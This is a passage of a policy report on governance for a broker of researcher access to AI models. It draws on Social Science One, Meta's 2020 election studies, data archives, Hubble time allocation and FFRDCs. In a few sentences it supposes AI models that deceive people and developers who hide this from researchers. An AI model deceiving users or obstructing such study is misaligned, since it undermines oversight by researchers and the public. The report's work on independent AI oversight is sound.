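Persily, who had left Social Science One in October 2020, called the episode "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community". He also said it showed the need for laws that force companies to share data. By then Social Science One was based at a Harvard institute and relied on a small endowment. It could still approve applicants, but it could not audit a dataset of tens of trillions of numbers produced by a system it had no right to inspect.

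### The 2020 election studies

In the spring of 2020, while researchers were using the flawed dataset, Facebook (now Meta) started a more ambitious project. It invited academics connected with Social Science One to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during that year's American election. Some consenting users would stop using the platforms for a while, and others would get a changed feed, such as one that showed the newest posts first instead of those chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The team planned 17 papers.

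The academics had good formal terms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

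The funding differed from Social Science One's. Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money for themselves. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. Staying off the payroll helped make these academics financially independent, but it also meant that Meta's researchers held the data and ran the analyses, while the outsiders checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen.

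Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's official observer, or rapporteur. He attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he praised the studies as rigorous and trustworthy but did not want anyone to copy the arrangement. He described the academics as having "independence by permission", which was also the title of his article in *Science*. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that such independence "is not independent at all".

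Wagner's examples make that judgment more persuasive, though it sounds harsh for a project in which the academics controlled nearly every word. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics regretted not having that data, and a Meta researcher answered that the team could have used network data after all, because another paper in the project was using a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Social Science One's commission was supposed to solve this problem by letting outsiders learn what to ask for.

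The order of the papers also favoured Meta. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, several headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. The order has an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) were still publishing results from the project almost five years after the election, when the early headlines had already influenced public opinion.

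Meta quickly offered its own interpretation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, described the papers as adding to evidence that the platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg went beyond the findings, and *Science* also objected. The academics had at least persuaded Meta to hold back Clegg's statement until the papers were published.

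Several members of the team were longtime critics of Meta, though Wagner concedes that people could see scholars from Social Science One as "pre-vetted". One of these critics, Rebekah Tromble, had signed the European advisers' complaint just months before the project began.

#### A feed that changed during the experiment

In one of the first papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed with the newest-first feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

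However, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to its usual feed around the election, many of them temporary and meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% between election day and early March, and concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the advantage in the original study.

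This doesn't refute the study. By the critics' dating, the emergency period covers only a little over half of the experiment, and they acknowledge that the timing doesn't match exactly. They also measured untrustworthiness differently, using ratings of news outlets instead of users' records of posting false content. But data from a period of emergency measures can't show what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month.

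Guess and colleagues had already written that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta and its research partners replied to the criticism that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time. *Science* decided that no correction was necessary, though its editors worried about how people would cite the paper before the 2024 election, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The reply defends the researchers' freedom to reach their own conclusions, which the critics hadn't questioned, but doesn't explain why the paper left out the changes.

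An AI developer could cause the same trouble without bad intent. If it updated a model's safeguards in the third month of a six-month study of deception, the researchers might credit the model with an improvement that the developer planned to reverse. A broker's agreement should therefore require the developer to freeze the version under study or keep a dated log of changes that the researchers can publish.

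### A broker with no claim to the data

Bagchi and colleagues made their discovery with the Social Science One dataset, and Giglietto made his by comparing that dataset with Facebook's public report. Outsiders caught both problems because Facebook had released two sets of figures for different purposes and somebody thought to compare them. This method is useful, but it depends on luck and is getting harder. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* showed in November 2025 that Social Science One was still taking applications for the URLs dataset, which stops in October 2022.

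King and Persily's design dealt well with the risks it could control. The foundations' money was independent, academics ran the peer review, and there is no sign that Facebook suppressed a finding. But the broker had no legal claim to the data, so it couldn't make Facebook deliver on time, provide data on individuals or keep the dataset up to date. It also couldn't reliably check what it received. Better funding would have helped with the checks, but even a very rich broker would have needed Facebook's permission to look at the original records.

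The founders, King and Persily, defend the model by arguing that no company would share data without keeping some control over topics, and that academics who insist on more will get nothing. They were probably right about 2018, when no law obliged Facebook to give researchers anything. The project also produced knowledge that would not otherwise exist, including the evidence that Bagchi and colleagues used against a paper whose findings suited Meta. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, consider the model reasonable for very sensitive data about individuals, though not for every kind of data. However, Facebook refused to share data about individuals.

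Still, the defence is a better reason to accept limited data than to accept unchecked data. Giglietto found the error without any secret information, by comparing the dataset with a published report. Before the release, the commission could have made a similar comparison a condition of endorsing the dataset, and Facebook would have had little reason to refuse. An AI broker could likewise send the same few thousand prompts to the model it receives and to the public version, then compare the responses. An unreleased model has no public version, so the broker's engineers would need a right to inspect the developer's records.

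The founders stopped relying on voluntary sharing fairly soon. When they released the dataset in February 2020, they urged European and American regulators to consider compelling companies to share privacy-protected data, well before the error angered Persily further. Munger goes further in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that platforms change too fast for academic studies to keep up, so the law should make them measure and disclose their own effects. That would put a lot of trust in the companies' measurements. Because Facebook's error left about half of its US users out of the data, it would be safer to compel disclosure and also let outsiders check the figures.

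## Data archives that have lasted: ICPSR and the UK Data Service

Social Science One had to ask Facebook for all the data it gave researchers. A data archive instead collects copies of datasets that other people have made, such as surveys and election results, and shares them with researchers. Two large social science archives, one American and one British, have done this since the 1960s. Hundreds of member universities govern the American archive, while a single public funder pays for most of the British one.

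### A consortium of universities

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) is based at the University of Michigan, which founded it with 18 other universities in 1962. In a review written about 25 years later, Blalock, Bogue and colleagues counted 325 dues-paying members. The Center for Research Libraries (CRL) reports 369 members for 1997–98 and 740 for 2012–13. ICPSR had 824 in June 2025.

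Although ICPSR is a consortium, most of its income comes from grants and contracts for particular pieces of work, not from dues. According to its annual report for the year to June 2024, these "sponsored project awards" brought in $20 million of its $27.4 million income, or 73%. Dues brought in $4.7 million, or 17%, and a summer school in research methods brought in $1.9 million. Federal agencies and foundations both make such awards, but the report doesn't give separate totals for them.

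The average ICPSR member pays about $5,700 a year, though the rate depends on the type of institution. If one university left, ICPSR would lose roughly 0.02% of its income, so no member can get its way by threatening to quit.

ICPSR's *Constitution* gives each member one vote, regardless of the dues it pays. Each institution chooses a representative, often a data librarian, and the representatives elect a twelve-person Council from candidates at member institutions. Council members serve for four years, and half the seats are up for election every two years. ICPSR's bylaws also let companies buy subscriptions to the data but bar subscribers from taking any part in governance. A broker could copy that rule and take fees from AI developers without giving them seats on its board.

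Council elections are probably less competitive than they sound. The committee that nominates candidates consists of the Council's chair, the Council members in the second half of their terms and at least two outsiders whom the chair picks. Representatives can add names, but ICPSR's website describes them as "approving" six new members each time. A Council that largely chooses its successors could become less responsive to the people it represents. But a majority of the representatives can change the bylaws without the Council's consent.

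#### What the Council controls

The Council sets the dues, approves the budget and makes the rules for seeking grants. Under a 1998 contract, the *Memorandum of Agreement*, it shares power over staff with Michigan's Institute for Social Research, which houses ICPSR. When ICPSR needs a new director, a search committee with members from both sides recommends at least two candidates, and the Council chooses one. The institute's director makes the offer, sets the salary and reviews the new director's performance every year.

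The two sides have also agreed on how they would separate. Either can leave with a year's notice, and two consecutive budget rejections by the Council count as notice. The consortium would keep any remaining money and the right to distribute the data, and the university would keep the computers. This gives Michigan a reason to treat the members well. But the staff all work for the university, so the Council would have to rebuild the archive elsewhere and would presumably do so only after a very serious quarrel.

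Michigan's influence may have grown since then. In the University of Michigan's (2015) advertisement for the director's job, the director was to report to both the Council and the head of the institute. In its later advertisement, the director reports only to the head of the institute, whom the Council "advises". This may just be loose wording, because the formal agreement still gives the Council its choice of director. A broker inside a university would need to watch for influence shifting to its host in the same way, because the host deals with the director every week and an elected council normally meets twice a year.

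### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the National Science Foundation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Institute of Museum and Library Services terminated grants to ICPSR. According to ICPSR's *Council Minutes* (2025), the director, Margaret Levenstein, told the Council in June that the archive was still financially stable and that she expected a surplus of $1.6 million for the year.

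ICPSR could absorb the losses partly because it had more than 160 sponsored projects and $10 million in reserves. The reserves would cover about four months of spending on a total budget of roughly $30 million, and Levenstein wanted to increase them to six months. Few new organisations could save that much, so a broker's founders would have to ask for a reserve at the start.

ICPSR's dues were less secure than one might expect with 824 separate payers. It expected to collect about $4.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, short of its $5.15 million goal. Some large universities were negotiating over whether to stay, and Sweden planned to end its national membership because of budget cuts. Having many small payers protects an archive when they get into trouble at different times, but American universities were losing federal money at the same time as ICPSR was.

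The federal government also affected what the archive could collect and share. Agencies had removed questions about gender identity and sexuality from some of their data, and Levenstein warned that pressure tied to federal funding was leading researchers to censor themselves. ICPSR was taking legal advice on new limits on sharing bulk data with users in six countries, including China and Russia. Federal agencies were still paying for some of ICPSR's projects when its staff copied more than 1,500 government datasets that they feared would disappear. This work attracted more individual donations in six months than ever before.

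In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed dismantling the part of the National Science Foundation that supports social science, according to *Volume 45 Issue 8* (2026) from COSSA, an association that lobbies for social scientists. The proposal was a budget request, which Congress can reject, as it did with most of the science cuts proposed for the previous year. If the proposal succeeded, ICPSR could lose future grants and deposits, because many of the researchers who create datasets depend on the same money.

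### One large public payer

The British archive began in 1967 as the Social Science Research Council Databank (ADR UK, *ESRC releases Future Data Services Phase One Report*, 2025). It is now the UK Data Archive at the University of Essex and leads a partnership, the UK Data Service. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science with public money, has supported this work for nearly 60 years, according to the UK Data Service's *Beyond 10,000*.

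The UK Data Service announced that its current award is £37.5 million over six years, to 2030. That averages £6.25 million a year. Five organisations share the award, and £7 million of it goes to Manchester for training and user support, according to the University of Manchester's *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training*. The service also takes part in two European Union projects, but it could hardly operate on such grants if the ESRC withdrew its funding.

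The ESRC decides what to fund, and British researchers don't elect the people who run the UK Data Service. The ESRC has been reconsidering all its data services, and a review it published in November 2025 recommended that they work together more closely. *Future data services*, from UKRI, the ESRC's parent body, describes the aim as a "federated" system, in which separate services cooperate without merging. The program has so far spent £3 million on nine pilot projects and left the UK Data Service in place.

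The program's second phase runs until 2031, a year after the UK Data Service's award ends. The ESRC could therefore use the next award to give the service a different job or replace it. Researchers can object through a user panel, and outsiders sit on the program's board, but neither gives users a vote. On the other hand, British researchers can use the archive without first persuading their university to pay dues.

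### Three levels of access

The UK Data Service divides its data into three levels by how easily someone could identify the people in it. Anyone can download open data, such as tables of census totals, without registering. To get safeguarded data, which includes most surveys of individuals, users must register and accept a licence that forbids them to try to identify anyone. Some depositors add conditions, such as a right to approve each use.

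Controlled data carries the most risk, usually because it includes details such as exact places or rare occupations. Researchers can't download it, so they work on the archive's computers through a secure connection or in a supervised room. They also need accreditation, which the UK Statistics Authority grants for most official data under a 2017 law. An applicant must show that she has suitable qualifications or experience working with statistics, take a course on handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration. A separate panel considers her project, because accreditation doesn't entitle her to see all the data.

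Staff judge requests for controlled data using the Five Safes, a test that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at Britain's statistics office in the early 2000s. Suppose an economist wants to know whether people in small towns stay unemployed longer after a factory closes. The safeguarded version of the Labour Force Survey gives only each person's region, so she requests the controlled version, which identifies the smaller area where each person lives.

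The first test is whether the project is safe, meaning that it is lawful, serves the public and needs the detailed data. Hers needs it because regional data are too coarse to show the effect of one factory. "Safe people" means that she and anyone working with her are accredited. "Safe settings" means that she analyses the survey on the archive's servers and can't copy it to her laptop. "Safe data" means that the archive removes names and addresses and gives her only the variables she needs.

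The last test, safe outputs, applies after she has done the work. She wants to publish a table of unemployed people by town, age and former job, but one cell contains a single 62-year-old welder whom his neighbours would recognise. The archive's staff would refuse to release it until she combined some of the groups. They check only whether the table reveals anything about an individual, not whether it embarrasses the minister responsible for the town. Prepublication review is much less dangerous when the reviewers answer such a narrow question and don't work for the organisation under study.

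A broker could adapt most of this to AI. Researchers who only need prompts and replies could use an open level, while those who need activations or a helpful-only model could work in a controlled environment. Accredited teams would not have to prove their competence again for every study. Safe outputs would be harder to judge. A statistician can count the people in a table cell, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a prompt that makes a model misbehave would help a criminal. The same stages could still work if the broker wrote down what its reviewers may remove and kept developers out of those decisions.

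### Reviewing applications for Meta

ICPSR has also brokered access to a company's data. In 2022 Meta gave $1.3 million to help ICPSR build its Social Media Archive (SOMAR), according to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive* (2022). The next year Meta opened its Content Library, a searchable collection of public Facebook and Instagram posts, updated in near real time. Researchers could use it through a website or an API.

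According to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products* (2023), every application at first had to go through ICPSR. ICPSR also ran the secure computers on which researchers used the API, and its staff reviewed the results that researchers wanted to take out. The announcement has no information about who paid for the reviews. Meta's gift was for building the archive, so the company may not have paid for the reviews as well.

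ICPSR's part in the library then shrank. SOMAR told researchers in its *FAQ* that they would soon be able to use the API on Meta's secure computers instead of ICPSR's. On 8 December 2025, applications to use the library moved to Meta's website (SOMAR, 2026). SOMAR says it neither manages nor reviews these applications, which are now reviewed by CASD, a French center that gives researchers secure access to confidential data.

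Meta had a respectable reason for the change. CASD's *New project with Meta* describes the aim as faster processing, with criteria that would keep the assessment independent. Meta's *Get access* estimates two to three weeks for CASD's review and about the same for Meta's own processing. If a paper relies only on the library, Meta doesn't ask to see it before publication, which is better than the terms Facebook gave Social Science One.

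But Meta chose the new reviewer, and CASD already had a contract to supply Meta with technology for secure access. Neither CASD's announcement nor ICPSR's mentions who pays for the reviews. A reviewer that a company can replace by moving an application form has some reason to keep the company happy, even if its governing council is independent. Nothing suggests, though, that ICPSR lost the work because it approved the wrong people.

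Researchers can still use the library on ICPSR's computers, but since March 2026 new users have had to pay $1,000 to start and $371 a month. Four new users would pay about $12,900 in total for six months. Using Meta's computers is free, because Meta can afford to charge nothing, while ICPSR has to recover its costs. Researchers with little money will therefore probably study Meta on computers that Meta runs.

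### Many small payers or one large one

Both archives have lasted about 60 years, so their history doesn't show that one source of money lasts longer than the other. The UK Data Service's main income is set until 2030, while ICPSR collects dues every year and has to keep winning grants. However, ICPSR can lose several funders at once and carry on, as it did in 2025. If the ESRC didn't renew its award, the UK Data Service would lose most of its money on a single date.

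Researchers have more control at ICPSR, but mainly over the part that their universities pay for. The Council can decide whether ICPSR should seek a federal grant, but it can't make federal agencies offer grants for the work that members most want. A broker that got 17% of its income from dues and 73% from grants might have a fully elected board and still spend most of its time on its grant-makers' priorities.

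Membership dues would be a good way to pay for a broker's core staff. If 800 universities each paid $5,700 a year, they would raise about $4.6 million, which could pay for application reviewers and an appeals panel independent of developers, but not for large amounts of computing. Dues would also grow too slowly to rely on from the start, since ICPSR took about 25 years to reach 325 members. A public grant lasting several years could fund the early work while membership grew, and universities that joined later would be paying to keep a service their researchers already used.

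A single public funder makes it easier to treat researchers equally, because their access doesn't depend on whether their university has joined. ICPSR lets individuals from other institutions pay for data, but a team at a poor university may not be able to afford membership or the fee. Dues also give the vote to institutions that can pay, so a broker that relied on them should reserve some seats for researchers who can't pay.

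### What an archive has that a broker would not

The archives' independence rests on having their own copies of the data, which no arrangement of dues or grants can supply. A depositor gives ICPSR a copy of a dataset and the right to share it, and ICPSR still has that copy if the depositor later dislikes what researchers find. In the year to June 2024, the most downloaded study at ICPSR was a 1995–1996 survey about middle age in America. A researcher can test a 20-year-old claim based on that survey against the same data.

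A developer that runs its own model can alter it between two experiments or switch it off before anyone has checked the results. The broker would then have only its agreements and a list of approved users.

ICPSR still handles applications for the Meta data it has a copy of, but it lost that role for the service Meta was still running. According to SOMAR's application guide, researchers apply to ICPSR for data from the 2020 election studies but now apply to Meta for the Content Library.

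An archive can't make a government agency ask a question that it has dropped from next year's survey, but the archive's copies protect past research. A broker could get some of that protection by asking developers to deposit models when they retire them. It would need a very secure building, because a stolen model could be dangerous, and expensive chips, because a stored model is useless for experiments unless somebody can run it. The four researchers who want to study an unreleased model would gain nothing at first. Once the developer had retired and deposited the model, another team could repeat their tests without asking the developer to turn it back on.

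## Researchers in charge of a scarce instrument: the Space Telescope Science Institute

Unlike an archive, which can send the same survey to a thousand researchers, a telescope can point at only one patch of sky at a time, so somebody has to turn most astronomers away. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore does this for the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA, the US space agency, controls the telescope and pays for the institute, but a consortium of universities runs it and panels of astronomers judge the applications. An AI broker would be in a similar position, since it would also choose who uses a machine it didn't control.

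### Why astronomers didn't want NASA to choose

By 1966 many astronomers wanted outside experts to direct the telescope's science, according to NASA's *Not Yet Imagined* (2023), a history of Hubble's operations. NASA's relationship with scientists was strained, partly over the place of science in the Apollo Moon program. Astronomers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland expected to control the telescope's science. If they had, university astronomers would have had to ask their competitors for observing time.

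In *NASA In-House Astronomers*, Hinners lists the complaints he heard as NASA's head of space science. Outsiders thought NASA's own scientists were less able, got research money without real competition and had too much influence over the agency's priorities. At first he attributed the demand for an independent institute mostly to paranoia, and he still thought many of the complaints were wrong. But the critics were respected scientists, and he suspected they were partly right.

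Hinners also saw that NASA's staff liked building things and tended to put new projects ahead of running old ones, so a telescope meant to last for years needed an outside organisation to argue for it. AI developers probably have the same habit. A manager with one spare engineer will usually assign her to building the next model before helping outsiders study an older one.

In July 1976 a committee led by Donald Hornig, a former science adviser to President Johnson, met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and wrote the National Research Council's *Institutional Arrangements for the Space Telescope* (1976). According to STScI's *About the Institute*, the committee recommended an independent institute to guide the project over the long term, involve astronomers around the world and distribute the data. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy (AURA), founded in 1957 to run the national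 observatory on Kitt Peak in Arizona, already provided a model.

Goddard opposed the institute, which would reduce its control. NASA's leaders accepted it in 1978 but kept control of the telescope in orbit. Five university consortia bid to run the institute, and AURA won in January 1981. Since then the institute has chosen the observations while NASA flies the telescope. An AI company could agree to the same division by keeping a model on its own servers and letting a broker choose who studies it. But NASA wanted discoveries from Hubble, whoever made them. A developer may prefer that nobody discovers its model deceiving people, so it would have more reason than NASA had to use its control of the servers to obstruct the researchers the broker chooses.

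NASA and the institute still quarrelled through much of the 1980s. NASA wanted an organisation that only served Hubble's users. Riccardo Giacconi, the first director, also wanted his staff to do leading research with the telescope, because he thought the best scientists gave the best service. In 1986 a NASA official suggested to a House subcommittee that a more limited institute would be cheaper. The institute wrote a 38-page rebuttal, and NASA soon disowned the official's report. These disputes concerned the institute's size, cost and software, not which astronomers got time on the telescope.

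### The 2026 round

In December 2025 the institute invited proposals from organisations of any kind in any country for Hubble's 34th round of observations. It expected to allocate up to 2,700 orbits, about half of them to small programs. Each orbit, one trip of the telescope around the Earth, takes about 95 minutes.

Astronomers had submitted 884 proposals by the April deadline, requesting 20,487 Hubble orbits, about 7.5 for each one available (Hamanowicz, 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). Competition is even tougher for the newer James Webb Space Telescope, which the institute also handles, with a ratio of 13 to 1 (Cowing, 2025, *Another Record Proposal Submission From JWST Observers*). At these ratios, reviewers must reject many good proposals.

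STScI recruited 94 astronomers to discuss proposals in panels and 112 more to grade other proposals on their own (STScI 2026). According to STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*, the reviewers come from the international astronomical community and judge proposals by defined criteria, and the institute watches for conflicts of interest. An executive committee that includes the panel chairs considers the largest requests.

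Bahcall and O'Dell's *Space Telescope Observatory* (1979) describes the original plan, which called for a selection committee drawn largely from outside the institute. Outside members matter because the institute's own astronomers may also want telescope time. The plan also promised at least 15% of the time to astronomers from the European Space Agency's member countries, in return for a roughly proportional share of the cost. A quota like this could undermine peer review if the funder's researchers were weak. But Europeans led 23% of the proposals in 2026, so the guarantee probably displaces few better projects. Several governments could fund a broker on similar terms.

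The reviewers advise the institute's director, who makes the final allocation. The director also has some discretionary time to award outside the yearly round. In December 1995 Robert Williams, then the director, used his to point Hubble at a nearly empty patch of sky for ten days. Some colleagues expected little from the observation, but the picture showed about 3,000 galaxies and became one of the telescope's most famous results.

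A broker's director would need a similar reserve for urgent studies, such as one prompted by an accident with a model. The reserve would also be the easiest way to do a developer a favour, so the director should publish every award and the reason for it.

### Taking the names off

Over 15 rounds, proposals led by women succeeded less often than those led by men. STScI's *HST Cycle 26 Anonymous Proposal Reviews* says nobody knew exactly why. According to Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, the gap was too small to be statistically significant in any one round, but became significant when analysts combined just three.

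The institute removed first names from the proposals' covers in 2014. In 2018 it adopted dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Applicants have to write without identifying themselves, so they can't use phrases like "our earlier discovery".

In the first anonymous round, 12 of the 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of the 351 led by men (8.0%). Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018) gives these counts and presents them as a reversal of the old pattern. But men would have been ahead again if one more place had gone to a man instead of a woman. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from an advantage of about five percentage points for men to about six for women.

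The 2018 round was also unusual. Reid explains in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that it covered only medium and large observing proposals and some archive projects.

WIA Report's *Eliminating Names From Research Proposals Boosts Women's Acceptance Rates* (2020) summarises a later study by Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk of 15,545 applications from 2001 to 2018. Before 2014, men were 5% more likely than women to win telescope time, and the bias disappeared when panels couldn't see applicants' gender. But the data ended in the year full anonymity began, so the study's evidence for full anonymity comes from a single round.

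The evidence that women were at a disadvantage is therefore stronger than the early evidence that anonymity removed it. Adopting anonymity was still reasonable, because it has little downside and could also reduce bias towards famous universities and established researchers. The institute has used it in every Hubble and Webb review since, according to STScI's *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews*.

### What astronomers can hold the institute to

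Astronomers don't elect the institute's director the way universities elect ICPSR's Council. They have influence mainly because they review the proposals. In 2026 there was about one reviewer for every 17 people named on a proposal, so over the years much of the field can serve on a panel and see how it decides. A director who regularly overruled the panels to please NASA would have trouble hiding it.

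Applicants who fail can compare the reviewers' written comments with the published criteria. STScI's *HST Peer Review Guide* makes writing these comments part of the reviewers' job. Comments help with an individual refusal, but only statistics could have revealed that women as a group were doing worse. STScI also publishes figures on who and what succeeded, such as the number of first-time lead investigators and the success rate for ultraviolet observations.

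A broker should publish similar figures, along with the access that applicants requested and the access they received, broken down by subject and developer. It would need to publish both because it could approve a request for a model's activations and then grant only chat access, whereas an orbit of telescope time is the same length for everyone.

These statistics would be less informative than Hubble's. Astronomers needed several rounds with hundreds of proposals each to confirm a small bias. A broker that got 40 applications a year could discriminate against studies of deception for years before anyone could prove it from the statistics. The broker should also publish a short reason for each refusal, without the applicant's name, so that outsiders can judge the cases themselves.

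Astronomers can take wider complaints to the Space Telescope Users Committee, which advises the institute on how it serves them. The institute publishes the committee's advice in its *Committee Reports*. A broker could use such a committee to learn, for example, that one developer always takes three months to set up accounts. But a users' committee is the wrong place to decide whether a panel misjudged one proposal.

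A refused astronomer can usually improve her proposal and try again the next year, because most stars will still be observable. A refused AI researcher may find that the developer has already retired the model, so a broker would also need a quick appeal process. Different reviewers should decide each appeal within a couple of weeks. Applicants should be able to appeal only over errors such as a reviewer's undisclosed conflict of interest, a criterion that the broker never published, or a developer's false claim that the access was technically impossible. If they could also appeal on scientific merit, and competition were as fierce as it is for Hubble, almost everyone who lost would have a reason to appeal.

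### One payer

Astronomers choose the projects, but they don't control the funding. When NASA (2025) announced the 2026 round, it warned that budget constraints would probably keep funding below historic levels. Congress mostly rejected the science cuts proposed for fiscal 2026, which included cuts to NASA.

Lower funding affects astronomers even if Hubble keeps working. O'Dell's *The Hubble Space Telescope Observatory* explains that the institute gives the observers it selects money as well as telescope time. An American astronomer could therefore get observing time and still struggle to pay a student to analyse the data. A broker could similarly leave the four researchers who want to study deception with permission to use a model's activations but no money for the computing. Peer reviewers can't prevent budget cuts, even if they divide the remaining money fairly.

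### Anonymous applicants and security checks

An untrustworthy astronomer can't do much harm with Hubble. Staff turn her plan into commands and send her the data, so at worst she wastes some orbits of telescope time. Someone with a helpful-only model could do far more harm, so a broker has to know who its applicants are, which seems to rule out anonymous review.

The broker could avoid some of this problem by copying the way Hubble works. Researchers would submit their experiments as code, and the broker's engineers would run them on the model, check the results and return them. Applicants would need much less vetting. This arrangement would suit a study that runs 10,000 fixed prompts, but not one in which researchers choose each question based on the last answer.

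For studies that need direct access, the broker could judge the science before it looks at the names. The institute did something close to this in 2018. STScI's *HST Cycle 26 New and Important Features* explains that each team sent in a separate description of its expertise, which the panel saw only after ranking the proposals. The panel could then disqualify a team that wasn't able to do the work, but it could not move a proposal up the list because of a famous name.

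A broker could give the later check to separate security staff. Suppose scientists rank the deception study third of 40 anonymous proposals, and the broker has room for six. The security staff then learn the four researchers' names, check their identities, employers and computers, and discover that one has an undisclosed post at a military laboratory. They could exclude him, require the team to work in a supervised room or, in a serious case, reject the whole team. The place would then go to the seventh-ranked proposal, so the security staff couldn't promote one they preferred. Because the broker had recorded the ranking first, it could count how many of the proposals the scientists selected were rejected on security grounds. It would also need to vet only the teams near the top of the list, which would save money and spare the others an intrusive check.

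The security staff would need to know which model and what depth of access the team wanted, but not what the team expected to find. This would make it harder to reject a study because its likely results were embarrassing. But some research, such as testing whether a model can design a virus, is dangerous no matter who does it. A specialist could check the anonymous proposal for such dangers during the scientific review and suggest a safer way to do the study.

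Anonymity would be imperfect, because few teams study the internals of frontier models and reviewers would recognise some of them. It would still help when the broker asks a developer whether a study is technically feasible. A developer that didn't know who had proposed the study couldn't easily keep out a critic by inventing technical problems.

The developer would have another chance to object when the team needed accounts on its servers. OpenAI insisted on approving every member of Transluce's team, and if it did the same with a broker's researchers, it could reject the critic at that stage. To prevent this, the broker's agreement would have to require the developer to accept the broker's security check in place of its own. A developer would probably agree only if it trusted the people doing the checking.

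## Federally funded research and development centers as a model for a neutral broker

The US government already has a way to create the trust that such a security check would need. It pays private organisations to run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), whose staff may see secrets that companies would not show one another. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, lists 41 of these centers, ranging from nuclear weapons laboratories to observatories. An AI broker could become another, but it would then have a government sponsor.

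### Access in return for staying out of the market

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of purchasing rules, has governed the centers since 1990. In July 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, posted a plainer version for agencies to adopt, *FAR Overhaul*. The two versions of the section hardly differ in substance. The first formal proposals to rewrite the regulation, which Government Executive (2026) listed in June, left this part out.

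An agency may set up a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A university, a consortium, another nonprofit or a separate unit of a company can run it. The agreement lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and kept its costs down.

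The center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government staff, buildings and data, and to data belonging to the government's suppliers. In return it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and not use its access to compete with private firms.

Companies cooperate with the centers mainly because the centers are banned from competing with them, as the centers' early history shows. RAND, now a large policy research organisation, began in 1946 as an Air Force project inside Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer. This was awkward because Douglas also sold aircraft to the Air Force, and in 1948 the project became an independent nonprofit. A similar problem arose in the 1950s, when a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, supervised the engineering of the Air Force's ballistic missiles and so saw other contractors' designs. Competitors objected, especially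 after Ramo-Wooldridge merged with a manufacturer, and in 1960 the Air Force moved much of the work to a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation.

AI developers are in much the same position as those missile contractors. OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers read its models' activations, but it might give that access to a center barred from selling models.

Companies still don't give the centers all their data. The Defense Department's centers sometimes had to ask hundreds of contractors for permission to use data, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. In December 2017 the department started a three-year pilot that gave centers easier access to such data. By September 2019 six of its ten centers had enrolled 33 projects, and 11 of the projects had left because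 the researchers found they didn't need the data.

GAO found that the department's agreements left out some of the protections it had promised contractors. Some centers also weren't certifying financial disclosures every year, although they had agreed to. Nobody reported a violation, but the department never confirmed that everyone had followed the rules.

The pilot covered data that the Defense Department already held. A developer that hasn't given the government anything would have no obligation to share with an FFRDC, and NIST's testing center has only voluntary agreements with frontier developers. FFRDC status could make a developer more willing to provide access to its models, but it couldn't require the developer to do so.

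A developer that trusts the broker might still not trust its users. At a defense center, employees usually read the confidential material and write the report themselves. A broker would give access to university researchers, any of whom might also advise a rival developer. The researchers would have to accept the same disclosure rules as the center's staff, at least while they had access.

### MITRE's cybersecurity center

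The closest existing model for an AI broker is NIST's cybersecurity center. It brings companies and public bodies together to work out how businesses such as hospitals and energy firms can protect their data with products already on the market. In 2014 NIST chose MITRE, a nonprofit that ran several other federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), to operate a new one in support of the center. Federal staff provide overall management, while MITRE supplies engineering, research and day-to-day administration. The FFRDC must not favor any company, technology or product, which helps competing vendors work together.

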